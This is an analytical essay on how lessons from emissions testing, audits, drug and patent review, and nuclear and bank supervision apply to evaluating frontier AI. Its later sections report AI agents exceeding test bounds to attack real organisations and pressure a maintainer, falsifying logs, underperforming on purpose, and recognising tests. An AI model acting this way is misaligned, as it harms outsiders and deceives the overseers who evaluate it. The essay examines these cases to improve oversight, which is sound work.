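The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) measures a car's exhaust in a laboratory, where a driver follows a published pattern of speeds with the car's driven wheels on rollers. Manufacturers do most of the tests, and the agency repeats some. It can also demand details of any software that changes how the emission controls work. The law bans software that weakens those controls in ordinary driving without a good engineering reason.

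From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that could recognise an official emissions test. It used signals such as the car's speed, its running time and the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is tested on rollers. When these signals matched a test, the emission controls worked fully. On the road, the software weakened them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs. An EPA engineer who repeated the official test would have got the same low readings as Volkswagen.

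The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, uncovered this partly by accident. The group knew that European diesels polluted more on the road than in the laboratory, and hoped to show that cars built for stricter American rules did better. In 2013, it paid researchers at West Virginia University to fit portable equipment to three diesel cars and drive them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit on most routes, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens had passed the standard test in a California state laboratory, so a fault in the cars was unlikely to explain the results.

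The results came out in May 2014. For more than a year, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and it recalled cars for a software update it said would help. California's regulators tested the updated cars, found they still polluted too much, and began to vary the laboratory test to find out why. They also refused to approve the 2016 diesel models until Volkswagen explained the excess pollution. In August 2015 a Volkswagen employee disobeyed managers and told Californian officials about the test-cheating software. The company formally admitted using it on 3 September, and later said that about 11 million cars worldwide had it.

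Regulators should have been ready for this. In 1998 seven makers of truck engines settled with the EPA over software that saved fuel on motorways but increased emissions. As a result, West Virginia University developed portable equipment to check trucks on the road. But regulators kept testing cars mainly in the laboratory.

The EPA already had the power to test cars under other driving conditions. Soon after the Volkswagen scandal broke, it told manufacturers that it would do so, but didn't say which ones. The EU added a road test to its approval process in 2017. Road results vary with traffic, hills and weather, so regulators still need laboratory tests to compare cars. The West Virginia team's evidence was convincing because it included both road and laboratory results.

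### Four kinds of concealment

The companies exploited different weaknesses. Wirecard's auditor received evidence through the company and people the company had chosen. Theranos decided which part of the building counted as the laboratory. Inspectors at Ranbaxy relied on the company's records instead of direct observation, and Volkswagen knew the test conditions in advance.

A company can use several of these methods together. Theranos was accused of both gaming a known test and hiding a room, and some of Wirecard's partner revenue passed through a Dubai subsidiary whose accounts, the Financial Times reported, EY had not audited. Problems can also be concealed without an outright lie. FAA engineers misjudged the Boeing 737 MAX partly because nobody had updated the documents they were reading.

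Each method of hiding problems needs its own remedy. Inspectors who made a surprise visit to Wirecard's head office would have found the same letters from the trustee. Volkswagen's cars would have passed a second laboratory test, and a complete tour of Ranbaxy's factory would not have shown when its staff had done last year's tests. An access regime can be very strong on one term and still leave a company plenty of room to cheat.

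### Who raised the alarm

| Company | Who raised the alarm | What they had that the inspector lacked | Time until the authorities or the company confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wirecard | Journalists and employees | Internal accounts, and answers from supposed customers | Five years from the first articles |
| Theranos | Laboratory employees, then a journalist | Daily experience of the Edisons | Almost two years from Shultz's complaint |
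| Ranbaxy | An executive | Company data on hundreds of products | Less than a year until the inspectors found the refrigerators, and eight until the guilty plea |
| Volkswagen | A nonprofit and university researchers | Measurements from ordinary roads | Sixteen months from publication |

Official inspectors were still essential. Thakur could describe false data, but the FDA had the right to open the refrigerators. California, unlike the university, could withhold approval of Volkswagen's new models. Outsiders' suspicions can help inspectors who are willing to listen, but in 2019 Germany's financial regulator responded to the reports about Wirecard by temporarily banning investors from betting against its shares, and filed a criminal complaint against two Financial Times journalists.

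Larger samples show a similar pattern. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17% of them, the media 13%, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%.

These figures leave out some of what auditors achieve. If an auditor spots a false invoice in draft accounts, the company may correct it and nobody outside will hear about it. Audits also deter some people from attempting fraud. Famous scandals are an even more biased sample, since they tend to be cases where official inspectors failed for a long time.

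Frauds that nobody discovers leave no case to study. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023) estimates that only about a third of corporate frauds are detected in normal times. The estimate relies on the 2002 collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to look closely at the old accounts. If those clients were no more dishonest than other companies, the extra frauds found among them indicate how many go unnoticed elsewhere. Undetected frauds may also work differently from detected ones. Wirecard claimed to hold cash that somebody would eventually ask to see, while a company that exaggerates a product's safety may never face such a check.

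### Evidence that comes through the developer

Evaluators of frontier AI get most of their evidence through the developer, including saved checkpoints, training logs, records of computing use and transcripts of internal agents' actions. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently in it, as Volkswagen's cars did. In the OpenAI investigation, Wijk and colleagues found that most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because the agents' software environments had been reset. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the investigators saw no sign that it had. They also looked for the action that had produced each of 100 random messages on the agents' message board, and concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Because OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the transcripts,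 this check was better at finding accidental gaps than deliberate ones. In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents themselves had made the record show a different command from the one they ran, apparently as small experiments. Records held by other companies, such as Hugging Face's own logs of the attack, would be the closest equivalent to a letter straight from the bank.

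## What do deadlines and fees do to the depth of a review?

An evaluator who runs out of time can miss a problem even if nobody has hidden it. Drug reviewers at the FDA work to published deadlines, and fees from the companies whose drugs they review pay for much of their budget. Researchers have argued since at least 2008 about whether this arrangement lets unsafe drugs through.

### How the FDA's review clock works

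Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 (PDUFA), drug companies pay fees and the FDA commits to target times for its reviews. The fees let the agency hire many more reviewers. The average review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

When a company applies to sell a drug with a new active ingredient, the FDA first takes up to 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review. It then aims to finish 90% of standard reviews within ten months and 90% of priority reviews within six, or about twelve and eight months after the company applies. Priority review is for drugs that could significantly improve treatment of a serious condition.

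The FDA can meet its target without approving the drug. If the evidence falls short, it sends a complete response letter listing what is wrong, and it gets a new target date when the company applies again. If the FDA misses the target, the company still can't sell the drug and doesn't get its fee back. The agency reports its record to Congress, so a miss is somewhat embarrassing and may make the next set of targets harder to negotiate.

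In the 2025 fiscal year, the FDA charged $4.3 million for a drug application that needed clinical data. It also charged companies a yearly fee of just over $400,000 per drug for most approved drugs. Fees pay for roughly two-thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs and, RAPS reports, about half of the whole agency's work.

A company pays the same fee whether the FDA approves its drug or not, so the fee doesn't reward a favourable decision the way an audit client's repeat business can. But the agency depends on the industry as a whole. The law expires every five years, and the FDA negotiates the next fees and targets with the companies before Congress votes on them. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) reports that critics of the law warned of a conflict of interest.

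The current law expires on 30 September 2027. The FDA has finished negotiating with the industry and published the proposed terms in August 2026. FDA minutes show that patient and consumer groups, which had separate meetings, asked for briefings to explain the technical content. The proposal keeps the existing review timelines, according to *What's New in PDUFA VIII* (2026), a summary by BIO, the biotechnology industry's lobby group.

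Under one proposed change, if factory inspectors find problems that could block approval, the company could meet with the FDA to discuss its repairs, and the FDA could extend the deadline once, by three months. At present, reviewers may have to reject a drug over a fault that the company could fix in a few weeks. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) adds that an outside body would study missed targets and extensions. Congress would also have to consider a 50% discount on the application fee for companies that run an early trial in the United States, though the discount is unrelated to how well the FDA reviews drugs.

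### Drugs approved just before the deadline

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that once the FDA had deadlines, it made many more of its approvals in the last weeks before them. They also found that, compared with drugs approved at other times, drugs approved in the final two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later getting a black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind.

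These estimates are very uncertain because the FDA approves few new drugs each year and companies withdraw few of them. The 95% confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8. Moving one or two drugs from one group to the other could change the result greatly.

Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* reported that the FDA objected to the study soon after it came out. FDA staff later disputed the data in a letter to the journal that had published the study. Carpenter and his co-authors corrected the data and published revised estimates, but stood by their conclusion.

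Approvals can cluster just before a deadline even if reviewers don't rush, just as students hand in most of their essays, including the good ones, close to the due date. Reviewers may also approve simple drugs early and spend the full ten months on difficult ones that would cause more problems later however careful the review. But the comparison group in the 2008 study included drugs approved after their deadlines, which were presumably difficult too, so difficulty seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

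Later studies mostly support the link. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, again found more withdrawals and serious warnings among drugs approved just before a deadline. They suggest that deadlines may cut short the final discussions in a review. Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 and found that safety problems arose 1.9 times as often among those approved close to their deadlines. Yet drugs reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many problems as the rest. Those were probably the easier cases, and they suggest that a short review isn't dangerous if the reviewer has finished the work.

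The best evidence of haste comes from unwritten deadlines. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021) found that regulators in several countries approve unusually many drugs in December, at the end of each month and before major holidays. Patients later reported more serious side effects from these drugs. The calendar has little to do with a drug's chemistry, so it is harder to argue that the drugs approved at these times happened to be the difficult ones. But companies can choose when to apply, so the dates aren't fully random.

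Even if deadlines do some harm, patients can also die waiting for a good drug. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster reviews under PDUFA were worth 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn took away 56,000 years at most. They converted the first figure from estimated economic benefits, so it isn't a count of patients saved. It also reflects the law as a whole, which changed both the deadlines and the number of reviewers. Carpenter and his co-authors thought the FDA could keep the speed by "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines" (quoted in Psychiatric Times).

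### Patent examiners with less time

Patents offer a cleaner test, because the US patent office gives examiners less time per application each time it promotes them. Examiners get about 19 hours per application on average, but those at the top grade get roughly half as long as beginners for the same kind of invention. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual examiners through these promotions.

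After a promotion, examiners searched less thoroughly for earlier inventions and granted more patents. The extra patents were of below-average quality. Promoted examiners also have more experience, which could change how they work, but Frakes and Wasserman took years of service into account.

The result makes sense given the examiner's job. The law entitles an applicant to a patent unless the examiner finds a reason to refuse, and finding one takes hours of searching, so an examiner with less time finds fewer reasons. A drug company, by contrast, has to prove its drug works, so a reviewer who runs out of time can at least say the proof is incomplete.

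AI evaluators are usually closer to the patent examiner. They look for dangerous abilities, and the developer can release the model if the evaluators don't find any. An evaluator given half the time will therefore tend to write a more reassuring report about the same model.

### Three kinds of deadline

American drug law once let a company start selling a new drug 60 days after it applied, unless the FDA acted. In September 1960, Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, thought the evidence of safety was poor. Each time she declared the application incomplete, the company had to send more data, and the 60 days started again. By the time the company withdrew the application in March 1962, doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Later that year Congress abolished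 automatic approval.

Kelsey kept thalidomide off the market because she could restart the review period and was willing to keep doing so. An overloaded reviewer could have let it through by doing nothing. The FDA still uses automatic permission at an earlier stage, when a company can begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after applying unless the agency objects. That is easier to defend because a first trial involves few people and the FDA can stop it.

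The EU's medicines agency has 210 days to assess a new drug, not counting the days it spends waiting for the company to answer its questions.

| Design | Example | What the company gains if its data arrive late |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by default | American drug approvals, 1938–1962 | The reviewer has less time to find a problem before sales begin |
| A target with no default | FDA drug reviews today | It can't sell any sooner, though the reviewer may have to rush or reject the drug |
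| A clock that stops | EU drug reviews | Nothing, because each late day delays the decision by a day |

A review clock that stops while the company answers questions gives it the best reason to answer quickly, but the regulator can abuse it. An agency that has fallen behind could ask an unnecessary question to gain another month. Requiring the agency to give a written reason for each question would help, as would publishing the total length of each review and the time the company took to answer.

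In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to set tighter deadlines of 18 months for decisions on new reactors and a year for decisions on extending the life of existing ones. The NRC may pause the clock only if the applicant fails to do its part. The NRC charges applicants by the hour, and the order enforces the deadlines by capping those fees. If the agency takes too long, it loses income, but the reactor does not automatically get a licence.

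In December 2025 the NRC finished its safety evaluation of a reactor that TerraPower plans to build in Wyoming, after about 18 months instead of the 27 it had first scheduled. The review began before the order, so the order can't be the only reason it finished early. We may not know whether faster reviews miss anything until the reactors have run for years.

The FDA went further in June 2025, when it announced vouchers that promise selected companies a decision within one or two months. The first approval came that December, for a long-acting version of an old antibiotic. In January 2026 Reuters reported that the agency had delayed two other reviews after its staff raised concerns about safety or effectiveness. The reviewers could take longer because a drug isn't automatically approved when the agency misses a voucher's target.

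### Days or weeks to test a model

Some evaluators got a week with a new Claude model, which is much shorter than a ten-month drug review. But we can't work out from drug regulation how many weeks a model needs, because the two jobs are different. A drug reviewer mostly reads evidence that the company spent years collecting, while an AI evaluator usually has to produce the evidence, which makes a week even less adequate. But an evaluator can also run thousands of tests at once, and none of them takes a year, as it can to test whether a tablet keeps its strength.

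The deadline for an AI evaluation is normally the developer's launch date, and it seldom moves when the developer causes a delay. Suppose an evaluator gets the EU code's 20 working days, but the developer takes four of them to get the connection working. Halfway through the 20 days, the developer sends a newer version of the model, and the evaluator has to repeat six days of tests. That leaves four days for new tests. If the deadline were extended to make up for both problems, the launch would move back by ten working days, and the developer would have a strong reason to have the connection working from the start.

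*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an order that President Trump signed in June, sets out a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the US government access to the most capable models for "up to 30 days" before other trusted partners get them. The 30 days is a maximum, so a developer could offer only three.

In practice the government has had more control than the order suggests. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, describes how the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models on 12 June, which took them off the public market. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. By 8 July the administration had cleared a broad launch.

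The twelve-day review was quick, but the administration has not published its framework, so outsiders can't tell what officials tested or what would have made the model fail. Developers can't plan for a review like this, and officials can favour one company over another without anyone noticing. Five Democratic senators complained in August about "unpredictable oversight" (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). Their *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026) called for a framework set by law. A published deadline would protect developers and speed up reviews.

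### When the evaluator misses the deadline

In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a version of approval by default. Under its plan, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, within a time limit set by law. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. If CAISI missed the deadline, even for lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

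In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a line-by-line critique from the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) objects that the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. If CAISI had enough staff to test two models a month and three developers each submitted one in the same month, OpenAI's plan could let one model reach the public without a finished evaluation. Developers would also have less reason to support a larger budget for CAISI. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead.

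OpenAI's worry is reasonable, since an agency that could delay a model indefinitely might do so through incompetence or spite. Limiting an extension to a fixed length would reduce much of this risk. So would requiring the agency to explain a missed deadline to a court, which could order it to decide by a certain date but could not order it to approve the model.

### The MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff, one of the five who signed the August letter, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. The act would require developers to get approval before releasing advanced models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call it a full licensing regime. Independent verification organisations would do the testing, whereas the SAFE AI Act would give that work to government evaluators.

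Today an evaluator that lacks a training log must either finish without it or give up, and the developer launches on time either way. Under a rule like this, the developer would need approval to launch, so the evaluator could say that it wasn't ready to decide, and the developer would have to find the log or wait. But the law would need to make clear that the evaluator can withhold a decision when evidence is missing. If officials had to approve any model that nobody had shown to be dangerous, they would be in the same position as patent examiners.

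Requiring approval would also increase the pressure on evaluators. A developer might lose its lead over a competitor if approval were delayed by a month, so its executives would be calling the regulator as the deadline approached. The drug studies suggest that reviewers are most likely to make mistakes at that point. The regulator could require evaluators to list their unanswered questions a week or two before the deadline. It could also give the final decision to someone who had not been dealing with the company.

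Developers also change their models much more often than companies change their drugs. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. A full review of every update would be unworkable, but a regulator could sort updates the way the FDA sorts changes to how companies make approved drugs. Companies need approval before making major changes. They can make some moderate changes 30 days after telling the agency, unless the agency objects, and they list minor changes in a yearly report. An AI regulator could require a full review when a developer retrains a model or gives it much wider permissions, and accept a notice for a small fix.

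According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act would require testing before a developer uses a model internally, while the MONITOR Act would control the model's release, which would be too late to address the risks of internal use.

### A fee pool for AI evaluations

A deadline is realistic only if there are enough people to do the work. According to Khan, one draft House bill implies a budget for CAISI of about $100 million a year. He thinks the main difficulty would be paying experts enough to leave the industry. Fees could help. If five frontier developers split that budget equally, each would pay $20 million a year, more than four times the fee for a drug application but little compared with what the leading companies spend on computing.

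As with the central pool in Gujarat, evaluators' pay wouldn't depend on pleasing the company. They could also hire staff before a model arrived, instead of during a three-week window.

But an agency with five payers would depend on each of them far more than the FDA depends on any drug company. If one developer moved abroad or stopped building frontier models, the agency would lose a fifth of its budget. If the fees expired every five years, as the FDA's do, those five companies could also bargain together for shorter reviews. Congress could make the fees permanent and set them by a formula, with a reserve to cover a year's lost income. It could also copy PDUFA's rule that the FDA may collect fees only if Congress keeps its own funding for the agency above a minimum level.

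## Where do these precedents fail for frontier AI?

Evaluators with steady funding could hire staff, but they would still lack a standard for how safe a model has to be. Accountants and nuclear inspectors have standards to apply, and the accounts and materials they inspect don't detect the inspection, as a model might. Seven such differences could make older industries a poor guide to frontier AI, though several are less unusual than they look.

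### No agreed measure of safety

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can use a plant's core damage frequency, an estimate of how often an accident would damage the reactor's fuel. Engineers list the events that could start an accident and multiply how often each happens by the chance that the safety systems then fail. If a certain pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, and the emergency cooling fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed, that route adds one in a million per year to the estimate. The NRC wants the total to stay below about one in 10,000 per year.

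Nobody can do this calculation for the risk that a model will deceive its developer, because researchers don't have a full list of the ways it could happen or failure rates for the safeguards.

But officials inspected reactors long before they had this measure. The first full estimate for American plants came out in 1975, almost two decades after the country's first large nuclear power station started up, and the NRC adopted safety goals only in 1986. Until then, regulators mostly asked whether a plant could survive particular accidents, such as a break in its largest pipe. This drew attention away from much smaller faults, such as the stuck valve involved in the Three Mile Island accident.

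AI evaluators can work in the same way for now, for example by testing whether a company's monitoring catches a particular kind of attack. They can also copy bank examiners, who have no single measure of a bank's safety and spend much of their time judging how well the bank finds and controls its own risks. Evaluators can't yet give a clean opinion on a whole model, the way an auditor can on a set of accounts.

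### Models that change within weeks

*Supervising what you cannot inspect* (Juneja and Sane, 2026) describes how financial supervisors used to check a bank's scorecard, a short list of weighted factors that the bank used to make decisions. Supervisors could trace each factor to the bank's documents, and the weights stayed the same over time. The AI models that financial firms now rent change continuously, so supervisors can't check them this way.

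Much of what a bank does also changes quickly. The JPMorgan portfolio behind the London Whale losses tripled in three months. Examiners therefore concentrate on the bank's limits, reports and managers, which change more slowly than its trades. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) similarly proposes that the law cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors examine a developer's governance and safety culture in depth from time to time, review major changes when they happen, and use software to watch the settings that change daily.

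Approval at release also comes too late to address the risks of internal use. Charnock and colleagues note that developers increasingly use their most capable models for safety-critical tasks and to automate parts of their own research. Laboratories that study dangerous germs are a better precedent here than aircraft factories. In the United States, a laboratory must register with the government before keeping anthrax or certain other germs and toxins, even if it never sells a product, and federal inspectors can visit without notice. So the speed of AI and its internal use count heavily against one-off product certification, but much less against inspecting the developer as an organisation.

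### Tests that harm outsiders

A model can also do damage during the tests meant to find out whether it is dangerous. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was measuring how well AI agents could hack into a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went beyond the exercise in 10 of 122 runs and took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

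AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters against hacking because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. It had also set up some runs wrongly, so the task seemed impossible by the intended route. Nobody was watching the test as it ran, and the institute's general security monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began.

Anthropic had similar trouble with the test environment of its partner Irregular, a private evaluator. After reviewing 141,006 test runs, Anthropic found that its models had broken into three real organisations while using that environment. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the instructions told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left it on. In one case Mythos 5 published a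 malicious software package, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. The earliest incidents dated from April, three months before anyone noticed.

A bank examiner can't hurt a stranger in this way by reading a loan file, but tests in some other industries can. The Chernobyl reactor exploded during a safety test in 1986. In a 2006 drug trial in London, six healthy volunteers ended up in intensive care after doctors gave them an experimental drug, TGN1412, within minutes of one another. European regulators now recommend giving a new drug to one volunteer first and waiting to see what happens.

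Evaluators could also take risks in stages, for example by running a hacking test without internet access first, then allowing a short list of websites, with someone ready to stop the test. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each test and is building live monitoring. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes software that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. In October, the company also restricted some internet access during testing, after disclosing that Claude had taken unintended actions on American government websites (IANS, *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites*, 2026).

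These limits make tests less realistic, so evaluators may miss things an unrestricted model could do. Still, the rules for drug trials and reactor tests are a better guide to this problem than the rules for auditors, which are based on the assumption that inspecting a company is harmless.

### Models that notice the test

Mythos 5 often claimed that the people it was attacking were simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports an AISI experiment, with no connection to the real internet, that tested how much this mattered. The researchers took a summary of the model's work from just before it submitted the malicious code, added facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue.

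Mythos 5 attacked every time, even with 16 such additions. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, it usually said, after about four additions, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. Adding a section that said not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 tries. A model's answers in an interview can therefore be a poor guide to what it will do in the middle of a hard task.

A newer Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, made no attacks in this experiment. The researchers think this may be partly because it more often suspected someone was testing its conduct. They left out OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra because it was so aware of the simulation that they couldn't trust the results.

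Models can become more aware of being tested without anyone training them to. o3's remarks about being tested rose tenfold during training meant to improve its abilities, before any safety training. It made these remarks in tests of its alignment, or whether it behaves as intended. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) adds that o3 made no such remarks in tests of its abilities, although it did reason more about how those tests would be scored. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* found a similar pattern in an openly published model, which mentioned being tested about twice as often after three more weeks of one kind of training.

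A model that recognises a test may also hide what it can do. In one experiment, OpenAI let o3 learn that a high score would prevent its release. A version from late in capability training underperformed on purpose in 1.7% of samples, and the released version did so in 10.8%. Any law or company policy that holds back models above a certain level of ability would create the same incentive.

Reading a model's written reasoning helps only while the model writes down its thoughts about scoring and oversight. In one experiment, o3 falsified a log in 95.2% of samples late in capabilities training but in only 0.7% by release. Its written remarks about scoring and oversight nearly disappeared over the same period. OpenAI couldn't yet tell whether the model had learned to behave better or to keep those thoughts out of its written reasoning.

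*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 models could tell records of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test as more test-like about 89% of the time and the weakest about 76%, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each closed model family, the newest model did best. The study asked the models to make this distinction, so it doesn't show that they would think about it unprompted or act on it.

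Researchers disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. OpenAI, by contrast, found that such remarks did affect how often o3 misbehaved. One outside evaluator has already declined to give an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026). This is similar to an accountant issuing a disclaimer instead of an opinion on a company's accounts.

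Volkswagen's cars recognised tests too, but engineers had written the software that did it. Nobody writes a rule like that into a model, so there may be no single piece of code to find. Evaluators do have one tool that other inspectors lack. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes how Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. This requires white-box access, and it may work less well on a model that was not deliberately trained to behave this way.

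Evaluators can also study records of ordinary use. When OpenAI sampled recent conversations with its internal coding agents, it could confirm reasoning about scoring or oversight in only about 0.01% of them. Precedents that depend on test performance, such as laboratory emissions checks, are therefore the weakest guide to AI. Bank examiners and drug inspectors rely more on records of normal operations, and their methods apply better to AI.

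### Secrets that nobody can take back

If someone steals a model's weights, the developer can't recall them, and the thief can give copies to others. Even API access carries some risk, because people can use it to extract training data or train an imitation of the model (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*).

A leak of nuclear secrets can't be undone either. In the 1970s the engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Dutch company where he worked, and Pakistan used them in its weapons programme. His network later supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Yet in 1983 a group of countries with centrifuge programmes agreed on terms for letting international inspectors into the halls where the machines run, with limits on what they could see and how often they could visit.

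Weights are easier to protect than a design in one way, because they are so large. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte, and the company lets at most one gigabyte a day leave the evaluators' computers over the network. Stealing the weights that way would take 1,000 days, but the evaluators could still send out 10,000 pages of plain text, or about 30 megabytes. The limit wouldn't stop someone from remembering a training method or a way around a safety filter, and a thief with physical access to the computers might not need the network.

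Khan was an employee, and in AI too a developer's own staff are probably a larger risk than inspectors, since many more of them work with the models. The danger of a leak justifies keeping weights on the developer's premises, but it is a weak reason to refuse inspection. Managed access remains a fairly good precedent despite this difference.

### Inspectors who borrow the company's tools

Most inspectors know less about a company's technology than its engineers do. AI evaluators may also need to use the company's computers, and even its models, to examine the evidence, as the Hugging Face investigators did. Goyal and colleagues add that the two sides limited that investigation to seven questions they had agreed on in advance.

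Goyal and colleagues also studied whether auditors could make up for limited access with other resources. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of a model each auditor could see, how many questions it could ask and how large the auditor itself was. The results depended on the task:

- To estimate how differently a model treated two groups of people, more questions and a larger auditor helped more than deeper access.
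- To catch a developer passing off the model's response to one input as its response to another, access to the model's internals was decisive.
- To detect lies by four openly available language models, auditors needed some view of the internals, but seeing more layers added little.

The first two experiments used very small models, so the results may not apply to frontier models. But they suggest that more compute can make up for some missing access when the developer is honest, and for much less of it when the developer is dishonest.

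The FAA depended on Boeing's much larger staff in a similar way. The International Atomic Energy Agency depends less on the countries it inspects. It tests samples at its own laboratories near Vienna and uses others in several member states, so an inspected country doesn't analyse its own samples. Evaluators could do something similar by having a different company's model, or an open one they run themselves, reread a random share of the records. A publicly funded computing centre would help too.

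Governments have so far spent little on this. The American testing centre gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth as much as its British counterpart, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The gap in skill and equipment is wide, but money could narrow it, so it doesn't make the older precedents irrelevant.

### A government with several interests

A government may buy AI for its army, want domestic companies to lead the world, and inspect those same companies for danger. Officials who found a serious fault would then be reporting it to colleagues who want the product.

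The American testing centre shows why this matters. It is part of the Commerce Department and was called CAISI before it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On 12 October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre.

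In November, two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The centre had no permanent leader. One director had lost the job within days of starting in April, and the next had resigned after a few months. The centre had also stopped publishing its findings on the safety of particular models, and in August members of Congress had begun asking why.

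Critics worry that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen. The former officials spoke anonymously, and nobody has shown that the White House changed a test result, but outsiders can't check while the centre publishes nothing.

Regulators in other industries have also had conflicting roles, and the usual remedy is to separate those roles by law. From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission promoted and regulated nuclear power while also making nuclear weapons. Congress split it up in 1974 and gave the regulation to the new NRC. The FAA had a legal duty to promote aviation until 1996, when Congress changed its mission after a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida. But separation took 20 years in the nuclear case, and it can weaken again, since President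 Trump could still order the NRC to speed up its reviews in 2025.

### Supervise, audit or wait?

Wills argues in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* that supervision might be the best way to manage AI's risks while allowing innovation. Supervisors don't need a complete set of rules, because they can demand new information when a model changes and decide for themselves what looks dangerous. That suits an industry that has no agreed measure of safety and whose products may recognise a standard test. Stein and colleagues found that public bodies tend to do more of the inspecting in industries dominated by a few companies, as frontier AI is.

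The same discretion makes supervision risky when supervisors use it badly. Wills's *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* accepts that supervisors are sometimes subject to little oversight themselves, but finds that they often use their power well. The record in banking is mixed. Tarullo's *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (2026) starts from the spring of 2023, when regulators closed three banks to which supervisors had wide access. These were three of the four largest bank failures in American history.

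Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors, who could form consortia when no single firm has all the skills. Their plan would reduce the harm a weak or politically controlled agency could do, but wouldn't remove it, because a public body would still approve the standards. Even an overseer outside the government can come under political pressure. The Securities and Exchange Commission appoints the board of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board and removed its chairman in 2021, a few months after a new president took office. Private auditors would also fear losing clients.

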